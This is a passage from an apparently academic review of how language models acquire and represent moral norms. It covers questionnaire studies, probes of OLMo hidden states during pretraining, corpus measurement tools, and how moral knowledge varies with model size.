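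The sentence frame partly explains these results. "Dangerous" was among the top three completions for 17 of the 26 phrases in the published list, including plain "eating", because the word often comes before "behaviour". The frame also failed for harming strangers, where "normal" tied with "dangerous", although the same phrase scored −1.0 on the moral direction, the lowest value on the scale. The completions alone would have suggested that BERT had no norm against harming strangers. The moral direction came from Sentence-BERT, which had extra training, so the score is good but not conclusive evidence that plain BERT contained the norm.

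But the frame doesn't explain everything. For "helping" alone, "good" came first and "dangerous" was not in the top three. Adding "old people" left the probability of "good" unchanged but made "dangerous" nearly twice as likely, or more. The score on the moral direction also fell, from 0.5 for helping to 0.1 for helping old people, whereas people approved of both. Two quite different methods therefore rated helping old people worse than helping alone, which suggests that BERT associated old people with something bad, perhaps illness, falls and death. BERT had absorbed the norm that helping is good, but a stronger association from the text interfered with it.

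Newer results also favour the view that most common norms are present. Chi and colleagues found that adding a short dialogue to a question often changed models' ratings of the same event, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Liga and colleagues' models usually scored acceptable ETHICS scenarios above unacceptable ones, even without training on the ETHICS labels. However, ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the pretraining text of later models may include copies of it, and therefore written examples of some norms that people rarely write down.

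One success, with suitable controls, is enough to show that a model has absorbed a norm, but one failed prompt is very weak evidence that it hasn't. Evidence of absence is strong only if varied wordings, a linear probe and a few worked examples all fail to reveal the norm. For facts, the *Sherlock Holmes* results come closest to that standard, since they hold across 35 models and two languages and don't depend on a model interpreting a question correctly. A comparable test for norms would pair an unstated rule with a misleading topic. For instance, it could compare "He pushed the stranger down the stairs" with "He pushed the stranger clear of the falling stairs" and check which sentence makes an apology more probable as the model's continuation.

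## Moral foundations in base models and their training text

A base model may hold most common norms and still give some kinds of moral concern far more weight than others. Psychologists have used questionnaires from Moral Foundations Theory to measure these weights in thousands of Americans. They found that liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give roughly equal weight to all five of the original foundations. If most of a model's training text came from one of these groups, its answers to the same questions might resemble that group's.

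### A questionnaire for a text predictor

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items. Some ask people to rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, and others ask them to rate how far they agree with a statement, also from 0 to 5. Because a base model only continues documents, researchers have to write a document in which a rating is the natural next word. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) used prompts that described the task, listed the permitted ratings, gave an example item with its rating filled in and ended with the real item. They varied the example's rating because a model might copy it. They put each item to the model 50 times, always in a fresh prompt, and took the most common answer.

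They then compared the models with 1,613 visitors to a psychology website, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students, each sample divided by political self-description. If $m_f$ is a model's score on foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is a group's average, the distance between them is

$$D = \sum_f |m_f - h_f|.$$

The table shows the closest group for each model when the prompt mentioned no politics:

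| Model | Trained further after pretraining? | Closest human group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | unclear | conservative Americans |
| GPT-3 Curie | unclear | conservative Koreans |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | yes | conservative website visitors |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | yes, probably with reinforcement learning | moderate Koreans |
| PaLM (62 billion parameters) | yes, on instructions | conservative Koreans |

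Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may have a slight conservative bias, which reinforcement learning possibly corrected in DaVinci3. The results only weakly support this. None of the five models is definitely a base model, because OpenAI offered Babbage and Curie in both base and tuned versions.

A model could also score close to conservatives without having absorbed any political views. In an invented example, liberals average 3.7 on care and fairness, 2.1 on loyalty and authority, and 1.3 on sanctity, while conservatives average 3 on all five. A model that answers 3 to every item differs from the liberals by a total of 4.9 points and from the conservatives by 0. Such flat answers are a realistic possibility, since Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found limited variance in models' responses.

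Abdulhai and colleagues checked whether the scores were stable by placing 50 unrelated dialogues from a collection of books before the questionnaire. The scores changed relatively little, but a model that habitually answered 3 would also have stable scores. Such uniform answers might also help explain a result in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), in which about 1,000 liberals simulated by a GPT model still had right-leaning moral foundations.

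Questionnaire scores have other weaknesses. Abdulhai and colleagues excluded the smallest GPT-3 engine, Ada, from their study because its continuations were often unrelated to the item. The order of the ratings may also affect the scores, as in other multiple-choice prompts, and printing the scale in reverse would be a simple test. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) moved their questionnaire results to an appendix because models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable.

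Even when a model's answers to one test are stable, they may not match its answers to another. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both the questionnaire and a set of short stories about moral violations in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* Each model was reasonably consistent within either test, but the abstract values it endorsed on the questionnaire contradicted its ratings of the violations in the stories. Two other models, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, gave no valid results.

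### Liberal and conservative completions

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) used a method that suits base models better, because the model only has to continue a text. The prompt contains a situation, a political identity and a verdict on the situation, and the model gives reasons for the verdict. Simmons combined 3,000 situations, a third of them from the ETHICS dataset, with two identities (liberal and conservative) and two verdicts (moral and immoral) to make 12,000 prompts.

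Simmons then counted the words in each completion that appear in moral foundations dictionaries, which are lists that assign words to foundations. If $w_f$ is the count for foundation $f$, its share is

$$P(f) = \frac{w_f}{\sum_{f'} w_{f'}}.$$

Suppose the liberal completion for a situation contains three care words, one fairness word and one authority word, and the conservative completion contains one word for each of the five foundations. The share of care words is 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so it is 0.4 higher under the liberal label.

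Under Moral Foundations Theory, the liberal label should raise care and fairness, and the conservative label should raise loyalty, authority and sanctity. Simmons tested four models with three dictionaries, and 49 of the 60 resulting effects went in the predicted direction. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. One of the four models was OPT-30B, a base model from Meta, so the pattern doesn't depend on post-training. The GPT-3 models, most of which OpenAI had tuned, showed smaller effects than the OPT family, but the tuned GPT-3.5 models showed the largest of all. Among five OPT models with 350 million to 30 billion parameters, the effect tended to grow with size (correlation of 0.69), but five models are too few to establish a trend.

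A base model therefore has no single moral profile that a questionnaire could measure, because it can continue the text of many different writers. If the prompt names no identity, the score reflects whatever kind of writer the rest of the prompt makes likely. Simmons's result also does not show where the two profiles come from. A model may learn to connect conservatives with authority and religion from their own writing or from articles by their opponents, so the labels could elicit either a stereotype or the group's actual values.

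### Newer models rate concrete violations

Later work has mostly tested chat models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 of them from six companies on 116 one-sentence vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. In one, a teenage boy on the subway chuckles at an amputee, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each violation from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

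On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and the larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings.

This seems to reverse the conservative lean that Abdulhai and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different instruments, and Nunes and colleagues found that those instruments can give conflicting results for the same model. Kirgis tested no base models, so the study can't show which stage of training produced the differences. The clustering by company could come from post-training or from differences in pretraining data, since each company assembles its own. One of Kirgis's suggestions about loyalty, that it often conflicts with honesty, fits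 an effect of post-training because developers deliberately train honesty. Giving the same vignettes to the base and tuned versions of one model would help separate the two explanations.

### Six probes in base models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) examines models' hidden states rather than their answers. It covers three base models from the Allen Institute for AI: OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with 7 billion, and OLMoE, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 subnetworks in a layer.

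The dataset has 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six foundations (the original five and liberty). Each pair matches a sentence about, say, care or harm with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For every foundation and every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, then tested it on the other eight. In the smaller OLMo-2, for every foundation, a probe at some layer reached 100% accuracy, though on only 16 test sentences.

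The main results are the cosine similarities between the probes' six directions, which averaged 0.26 over all 15 pairs at a representative layer of the smaller OLMo-2. The other two models gave similar values. The similarities would be close to 1 if a model had only one general detector for moral subjects, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated subjects.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, about a twentieth of the 0.26 for the moral probes. The non-moral average rose to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted all the concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of each with its own matched partners, so a shared pool can raise similarity for reasons unrelated to morality. The moral probes used matched partners,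 so this artefact does not explain their similarity.

Morality is one explanation for the overlap, but the comparison favors it because tense, number and topic have little to do with each other, whereas care, fairness and loyalty are all parts of one subject. Directions for six parts of any subject, such as six sports or six illnesses, might overlap to some degree, so a control of that kind would be more informative. Reblitz-Richardson names a different missing control, emotionally charged but non-moral text. That control matters because Liga and colleagues found that verdicts on moral and non-moral matters rely on largely the same components.

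Each probe separates sentences that concern a foundation from sentences that don't, so the six directions show how a model sorts moral subjects, but not which acts its text would condemn. A model could have a distinct direction for sanctity and still give sanctity little weight in its moral judgments.

Reblitz-Richardson reports that the directions span five effective dimensions, meaning that five principal components are needed to cover 90% of their variance. But six vectors can span at most five dimensions after subtracting their average, and six random vectors would also span five. The result therefore rules out only a single moral detector.

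It does count against the strict form of the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which reduces all moral distinctions to perceived harm. A weaker version is still possible, because the directions share a component and nobody has shown what it represents. The model also doesn't arrange moral text mainly by foundation. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the hidden states of the larger OLMo-2 without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations (an agreement of at most 0.03, where 1 is perfect). This fits what Park and colleagues found in sentence embeddings.

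### A test that could not succeed

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The similarities that Reblitz-Richardson published for one layer of the smaller OLMo-2 average about 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, which is practically no difference.

The study tested the prediction with a permutation test, which compares the real grouping with every other possible one. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only

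$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

ways. The $p$-value is the share of these ten divisions that separate the directions at least as well as the predicted one. Even if the predicted division came first, $p$ would be 1/10, or 0.10, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. No possible data could have passed the test.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and claims only to have found no evidence for the grouping. Still, in the smaller OLMo-2, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer, so there is no hint of the grouping there. The recent revision of the theory, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality, would allow a usable test, because seven foundations can be divided into groups of three and four in 35 ways, which lowers the smallest possible $p$ to 0.029.

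Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, rather than into the predicted groups. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. The pairing also appeared in OLMoE and persisted when the neutral sentences were made differently. But the pattern is weak. If six items are split at random into two groups of three, any two of them land in the same group 40% of the time. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so the 10 layers aren't independent evidence. At the layer with published similarities, care and sanctity scored 0.23, slightly below the average for all pairs.

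### How far 32 pairs can go

In the smaller OLMo-2, each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and learns them from 64 sentences. With so few sentences in so many dimensions, many directions separate the two classes perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the probe found the right one. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by resampling the pairs 200 times and retraining the probes. The average similarity between the new directions and the original ones was nearly always above 0.8 from layer 6 upwards, and slightly below that in the lower layers.

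Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the pairs share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from handwritten examples, and automated checks filtered them, so the "care" direction may partly reflect how one chat model writes about care. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the analysis in the larger OLMo-2 with 30 of the human-written vignettes that Kirgis also used. The six new directions again had positive similarities with each other. But each foundation's new direction was only slightly similar to its original one, with values from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. A component common to all moral sentences could produce such low values on its own, so they are weak evidence that both sets of sentences identify the same six concerns.

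The study's last experiment concerns dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. In one of its 300 scenarios, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the 15 possible conflicts and measured how much of its direction lies in the plane spanned by the two foundations involved:

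$$S = \lVert \operatorname{proj}_{\text{plane}}(v_{\text{dilemma}}) \rVert^2.$$

$S$ is 1 if the two foundations account for the whole direction and 0 if they account for none of it. $S$ averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by two foundations that weren't part of the conflict. So the two conflicting foundations are part of the model's representation of a dilemma, but they make up only about 12% of it.

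Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as mostly specific to conflict, such as tension and trade-offs. Much of it could be style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. The paper's analysis shows that differences of this kind explain the separation between the two types of direction. The two foundations contributed about equally to the plane, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the conflict before resolving it. That goes beyond the evidence, since the probes only separated dilemmas from neutral text and the experiment didn't require the model to resolve anything.

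### Counting moral content in text

Several of these studies draw conclusions about training text from the behaviour of models. Abdulhai and colleagues infer a conservative lean in the data, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes the pairing of care and sanctity to the statistics of the corpus. The direct approach is to count the moral content of the text itself.

The oldest tool for this is the dictionary method that Simmons used, though for whole documents researchers usually divide each count by the document's length. The three common dictionaries have about 600, 2,000 and 3,200 words. In the newest, each word has a weight for every foundation, based on how often people marked it in news articles.

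In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found serious faults in all three dictionaries. The two older dictionaries share only 281 words, and almost 90% of the words in the newest appear in neither of the others. A single use of "refuse" was enough to label a 140-word post as being about authority. One dictionary lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so two posts that differ only in which parent they mention would appear to express different values.

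The alternative is to train a classifier on text that people have labelled. Nguyen and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and about 87,000 labelled examples. Given one text that expresses a foundation and one that doesn't, their classifier scores the first higher 83 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the rules of thumb from *Social Chemistry 101*, the figure was 70 to 80%, while the dictionaries were often barely better than chance. The dictionaries' poor performance somewhat weakens Simmons's measurements, though random errors in a dictionary would be more likely to hide a difference between liberal and conservative completions than to create one.

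The choice of tool can change the conclusion. In posts about family and marriage from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, every foundation except fairness was prominent according to one dictionary, but only loyalty was prominent according to the classifier.

The labelled examples themselves give some idea of how moral content varies between kinds of text. The table shows the percentage in which at least one annotator saw each foundation:

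| Foundation | Tweets | News sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Loyalty | 31.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Authority | 33.4 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| Sanctity | 22.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |

These figures can't serve as estimates for a pretraining corpus. The tweets come from seven charged subjects, including hate speech and a presidential election, and the Reddit comments are about politics and everyday moral life. The news percentages are suspiciously even, perhaps because the researchers gave each annotator one foundation to look for in each article. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a foundation as present if a single annotator saw it, which raises all the percentages.

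Large language models can label the moral content of far more text than human annotators can, but researchers disagree about how well they do it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. By their estimate, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while the average human annotator missed 52.7%. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which describes the Reddit comments, reports that language models still perform worse than smaller classifiers trained for the task. The disagreement may come partly from what counts as a correct answer. Skorski and Landowska estimate the correct answer statistically from the labels of annotators who often disagree, especially on news, and their method allows for cases where most annotators missed something.

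Their models also raised more false alarms than people did, marking 16.1% of the texts without a given foundation as containing it (the human figure was 10.1%). For ordinary web text this is a bigger problem than the misses. Suppose that 5% of the passages in a corpus really express care. A labeller with these error rates would find it in

$$0.05 \times 0.806 + 0.95 \times 0.161 \approx 0.19,$$

or 19% of passages, and about four fifths of those would be mistakes. Most web pages are product descriptions, recipes and the like, so a census of moral content would need a much more precise labeller or a correction for its errors.

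### From the corpus to the model

No published study seems to have measured the moral foundations in a full pretraining corpus and then tested whether the result predicts the model's profile. Farid and colleagues come closest to linking training text with moral output. They took more than 26,000 moral answers from the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and searched its training data for the same wording. Only about 3% of the text matched, so the model copied little of its answers directly from the training text. Most of the matches came from web crawls. But a search for exact wording can't identify the documents from which a model learned a norm that it expresses in different words.

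A corpus profile might also be a poor predictor of a model's moral norms. Dictionaries and classifiers detect that a text concerns sanctity regardless of whether the author defends or mocks it. A library of sermons and a forum for former believers could therefore have similar profiles but teach a model opposite norms. If a base model can write as either a liberal or a conservative, an average over the corpus would at best predict its behaviour when the prompt doesn't indicate who is writing.

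The experiment would be straightforward but expensive. Researchers could train several small models on equal amounts of text that differ in one respect, such as how much of it defends loyalty, and then compare how the models continue the same vignettes. A less expensive start would be to count how often each moral foundation appears in the text that the Allen Institute for AI has already published for open models such as OLMo.

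## When moral knowledge appears during pretraining, and how it changes with model size

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models, so researchers can run the same moral test on a model at many points during pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By the last checkpoint, the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens, roughly 3.5% of the 2.2 trillion used to train the finished version.

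### Four probes over the first 36,000 steps

Reblitz-Richardson trained four kinds of linear probe at every checkpoint, each on a different type of minimal pair. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the model's 16 layers. The last column gives the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a sentence contains and ignores their order and meaning.

| What differs within a pair | Example | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe at step 36,000 | Bag of words |
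|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | Excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | She handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

At step 0, when the parameters are still random, the probe for loaded words scored 59%. Even an untrained network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, so 59% is a fairer baseline than 50%.

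The pair about lying shows why context makes the task harder. A probe can separate "betrayed" from "greeted" just by detecting the word "betrayed". Both sentences in the lying pair report a lie to the same parents about the same brother, and whether the lie is kind or cruel depends on its purpose. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 such pairs by hand, keeping the main verb the same and banning 47 strong words such as "murder" and "torture".

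The four onsets fall in exactly the order of the last column. The easier it is to sort a set of sentences by vocabulary alone, the earlier the probe succeeds. The order could therefore reflect this difference in difficulty, or it could mean that a model learns moral words first, moral context later and syntax last. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the order alone can't show which explanation is right. The gap between context and syntax is also uncertain. The figure of 5,000 steps comes from an average over four random splits of the data, and in the individual splits the onset fell anywhere from 4,000 to 7,000.

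The six moral foundations don't appear in any reliable order either. A separate probe for each had reached 100% accuracy in its best layer by step 3,000, and before that their scores differed by only a few sentences on a 16-sentence test. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that the directions for the foundations also settle into roughly their final arrangement between steps 2,000 and 5,000.

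### Testing the probe on an unseen kind of sentence

A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. The two versions in each of the 200 context pairs differ in one of four ways: the motive (as with the lie), the recipient (a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger), the consequence (a man keeps a secret to keep his sister safe or hurt) or the roles (a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner). Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its distinguishing words with the other three.

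In the finished model, the probe scored 84.8% on the unseen kind, averaged over the four choices of which kind to leave out, almost the same as the 85.8% it reached when trained on all four kinds. The bag-of-words classifier fell to 59.8% because most of the words that mattered were missing from its training data. Over the early checkpoints, the probe's transfer score rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000.

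This rules out a probe that has only memorised a list of words. It does not quite establish that the model derives moral meaning from context, because the bag-of-words classifier is a weak baseline. That classifier has no information that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, whereas a language model's hidden states contain plenty of such information. A probe that had learned to detect unpleasant words in general would also transfer, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are less mild than intended.

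The pair about bread counts against this explanation, because the better version contains the less pleasant word, "hungry", and the worse version contains "wealthy". In another published pair, someone offers a coat to either a shivering child or a bored heir. A detector of unpleasant words should get such pairs backwards, yet the probe scored at least 80% on every kind of pair it hadn't seen. A classifier trained on averaged GloVe vectors would make a better baseline, because those vectors carry the pleasantness of each word but no context. If it scored 65% on kinds of pair it hadn't seen, that would be strong evidence that the probe uses context.

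The labels are also debatable. Feeding a wealthy stranger is hardly immoral, and a judge who takes a gift for freeing an innocent prisoner is still acting improperly. Most readers would probably rank the two versions as Reblitz-Richardson did, but the probe recovers one person's ranking of 200 constructed English sentences.

### Adding noise when accuracy reaches its ceiling

The probe for loaded words averaged 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. The model was still learning, but the probe's accuracy was already too high to show any further change. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and measured the critical noise, which is the amount needed to push the trained probe's accuracy below 60%. An encoding with low critical noise is fragile.

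For a linear probe, the effect of noise follows from geometry. Suppose a sentence's hidden state lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at distance $d$ from it, and every number in the hidden state receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the sentence ends up on the wrong side is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example, every sentence lies at distance 2 in one layer and at distance 0.5 in another. Without noise, the probe is 100% accurate in both. With $\sigma = 3$, it is still right 75% of the time in the layer with the wide margin but only 57% of the time in the other, which has therefore passed its critical noise. Accuracy alone would have hidden the difference.

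At first, the encoding seemed to become more brittle during training while accuracy stayed flat. The average critical noise for loaded words fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Late layers also tolerated far more noise than early ones, about seven times as much at step 36,000.

The formula shows that this comparison is misleading because critical noise depends on the scale of the hidden states. If a layer's hidden states are all eight times larger, every distance $d$ and the critical noise are also eight times larger, although the layer sorts the sentences no better. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of the numbers in a hidden state grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size and repeated the measurement, the ratio between late and early layers dropped to about 2, and even that may reflect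 differences in the shape of the data. The average critical noise also became nearly flat over training, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

Reblitz-Richardson fairly presents the correction as a contribution in itself, since other researchers also compare layers by adding noise. But the correction also removes most of the apparent evidence about timing from the noise tests. After rescaling, the encoding of loaded words appears to change little beyond the first 4,000 steps on both measures. For the context pairs, the corrected average rose from 4.1 to 5.9, which Reblitz-Richardson also calls flat, though it could be a modest strengthening.

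### Fables, bare statements and Darwin

Noise was more useful for comparing training texts. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000, when the best layer's accuracy on loaded words was around 80%, and continued training it separately on three texts. The first was fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen (247,000 tokens). The second repeated bare statements generated from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong" (500,000 tokens). The third was a control without moral lessons, written by Darwin (420,000 tokens). All three runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

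| Text | Best layer's accuracy | Critical noise, first measurement | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 74% | 7.4 | 6 |
| Bare moral statements | 75% | 5.6 | 10 |
| Darwin | 75% | 6.9 | 7 |

Accuracy was nearly the same after training on each of the three texts, but the bare statements produced the least robust encoding. The model had largely memorised them. Its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the statements but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the fables. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that memorised templates produce narrow features that separate the probe's sentences by a small margin.

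The problem of scale affects this comparison too, because the hidden states were about 10% smaller after training on the statements. In a second analysis, Reblitz-Richardson replaced the coarse steps of noise with an exact calculation and rescaled the hidden states. Training on the statements still gave the lowest critical noise, 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts. But rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between fables and statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91. The result needs replication because this interval barely excludes zero and the experiment used only one random seed per text.

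Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that stories teach morality better than rules do. Darwin's prose left the encoding about as robust as the fables did, so the more likely explanation is that repetitive text does some damage. With every text, the model's accuracy at recognising loaded words ended slightly below its initial 80%. Each run covered only about 2 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the amount used in 1,000 steps of ordinary pretraining. A real comparison of stories and rules would have to vary them over billions of tokens.

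### Evidence on timing from other research groups

Reblitz-Richardson worked alone and studied only OLMo models. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined a different model in even finer detail, probing 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The probes tested whether a statement was true, toxic, stereotyped or mindful of privacy, and whether someone had tampered with its spelling. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated without a clear trend, and was highest in the middle layers. In OLMo-2 1B, the context pairs were also easiest to read from the middle layers once the model had learned to distinguish them.

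None of these properties is a moral norm, although toxic statements about minorities come close. The studies therefore agree on how probes behave during pretraining in general, which suggests that early success followed by a plateau is not specific to morality.

Qian and colleagues also estimated mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, between the hidden states and the input and between the hidden states and the labels. They report a phase they call fitting, in which the network takes in information, followed by one they call compression, in which it discards some of that information. So the representations kept changing after probe accuracy had levelled off, and this conclusion does not depend on Reblitz-Richardson's noise.

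Reblitz-Richardson intervened on the hidden states of OLMo-3 7B at three checkpoints to test whether the model uses the moral information a probe can detect. The average effect on the model's moral output was 0.01 at the start of training, 7.84 halfway through and 7.95 at the end. The test had no non-moral control. It also included no checkpoints between the start and the midpoint, so it provides little evidence about when the effect arose.

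Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran a more informative intervention on 17 checkpoints of the same model. They had each checkpoint continue stories about a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and stories about a harmless Alex. They subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless continuations from that of the harmful ones to get an "evil" direction. They then added this direction to the hidden states while the model continued neutral prompts, and another language model rated how evil these continuations were.

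The direction worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and its effect had stopped growing by about 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 1B had been trained on about 11 billion tokens at step 5,000, when the probe for moral context passed 70%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the models differ in size and the method can't detect anything until a model writes coherent text. Because of this delay, Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat their dates as upper limits. Their direction for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining, so the method doesn't give an early date for every trait. They got broadly similar results with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mix of text.

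The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, and this similarity rose steadily during pretraining. Evil is also a character trait rather than a norm. Still, a model can hardly write a convincing villain without some information about what people condemn, and here that information changed the text the model produced.

### Whether larger models know more or are easier to prompt

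The choice of test can also change when a model appears to learn something. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares easy and demanding tests of the same ability. For grammar, the easy test checks which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability, and the demanding test asks the model which sentence is more correct. In OLMo 7B, the easier tests revealed abilities earlier in training. An experiment that asks a model moral questions will therefore probably detect its norms later in training than a probe would.

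The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar. Demanding tests lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores, and the difference was significant for every task except the trick questions. In the Pythia models, however, the drop was about the same at every size. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already found that reading a model's probabilities directly generally gives results as good as asking it, or better. None of these tasks is moral, but the same problem applies to moral questions. If a large model beats a small one on them, it may have absorbed more norms, or it may just be better at recognising that the text calls for a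 moral judgement.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence for telling these apart. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested four base models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on ETHICS and on Norm Bank, the crowdsourced judgements used to train Delphi. With a single prompt and no examples, the 8-billion-parameter model was barely better than chance on Norm Bank, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 75%.

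They then used an algorithm that lets a model label the examples by itself. If $x_i$ is a scenario and $y_i$ its provisional label, the algorithm looks for the set of labels that maximises

$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other scenarios with their labels}),$$

with a penalty for contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above A. It starts from a few random labels, proposes changes and mostly keeps those that raise the total. No human judgement enters the search, so the model learns the format of the task from the examples but gets no moral information that it didn't already have.

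With this method, all four models reached at least 81% on Norm Bank. Most of the small Llama's failure had therefore been a failure of prompting. On ETHICS, the gap between the two Llama models narrowed without closing, as these approximate accuracies show:

| Task | 8B, plain prompt | 70B, plain prompt | 8B, own labels | 70B, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and justice | 58% | just under 80% | 80% | 94% |
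| Which of two events is more pleasant | 52% | 76% | 60% | 82% |

On duties and justice, the large model's lead shrank from around 20 points to 14. On pleasantness, which ETHICS includes as its utilitarian task, it shrank only from 24 to 22. Averaged over all the ETHICS tasks, the large model kept a lead of about 12 points. This is the best available estimate of how much more moral knowledge the larger model has, but it is probably too high, because larger models also tend to pick up patterns from examples better and memorise more of their training text, which may include both benchmarks.

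Factors other than size also matter. Mistral 7B, slightly smaller than the small Llama, scored 96% against the official labels on the commonsense part of ETHICS, ten points more than that Llama. This is higher than the agreement between Indian annotators and the official labels, so Mistral may well have memorised answers. The quality and quantity of the pretraining text could also explain such differences. When Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa on the hard ETHICS test, more pretraining text helped more than extra parameters did.

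In some results, larger models match human moral judgments less well than smaller ones. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences such as "In Kenya, divorce is always justifiable" and to the same sentences with "never" in place of "always". They then correlated the differences with national averages from the World Values Survey. For GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.210 at 117 million parameters to 0.161 at 355 million and 0.007 at 774 million. It also fell between two small OPT models, from 0.016 to −0.156. Trouble understanding a question is unlikely to explain these declines, because the method reads probabilities directly instead of asking the models questions.

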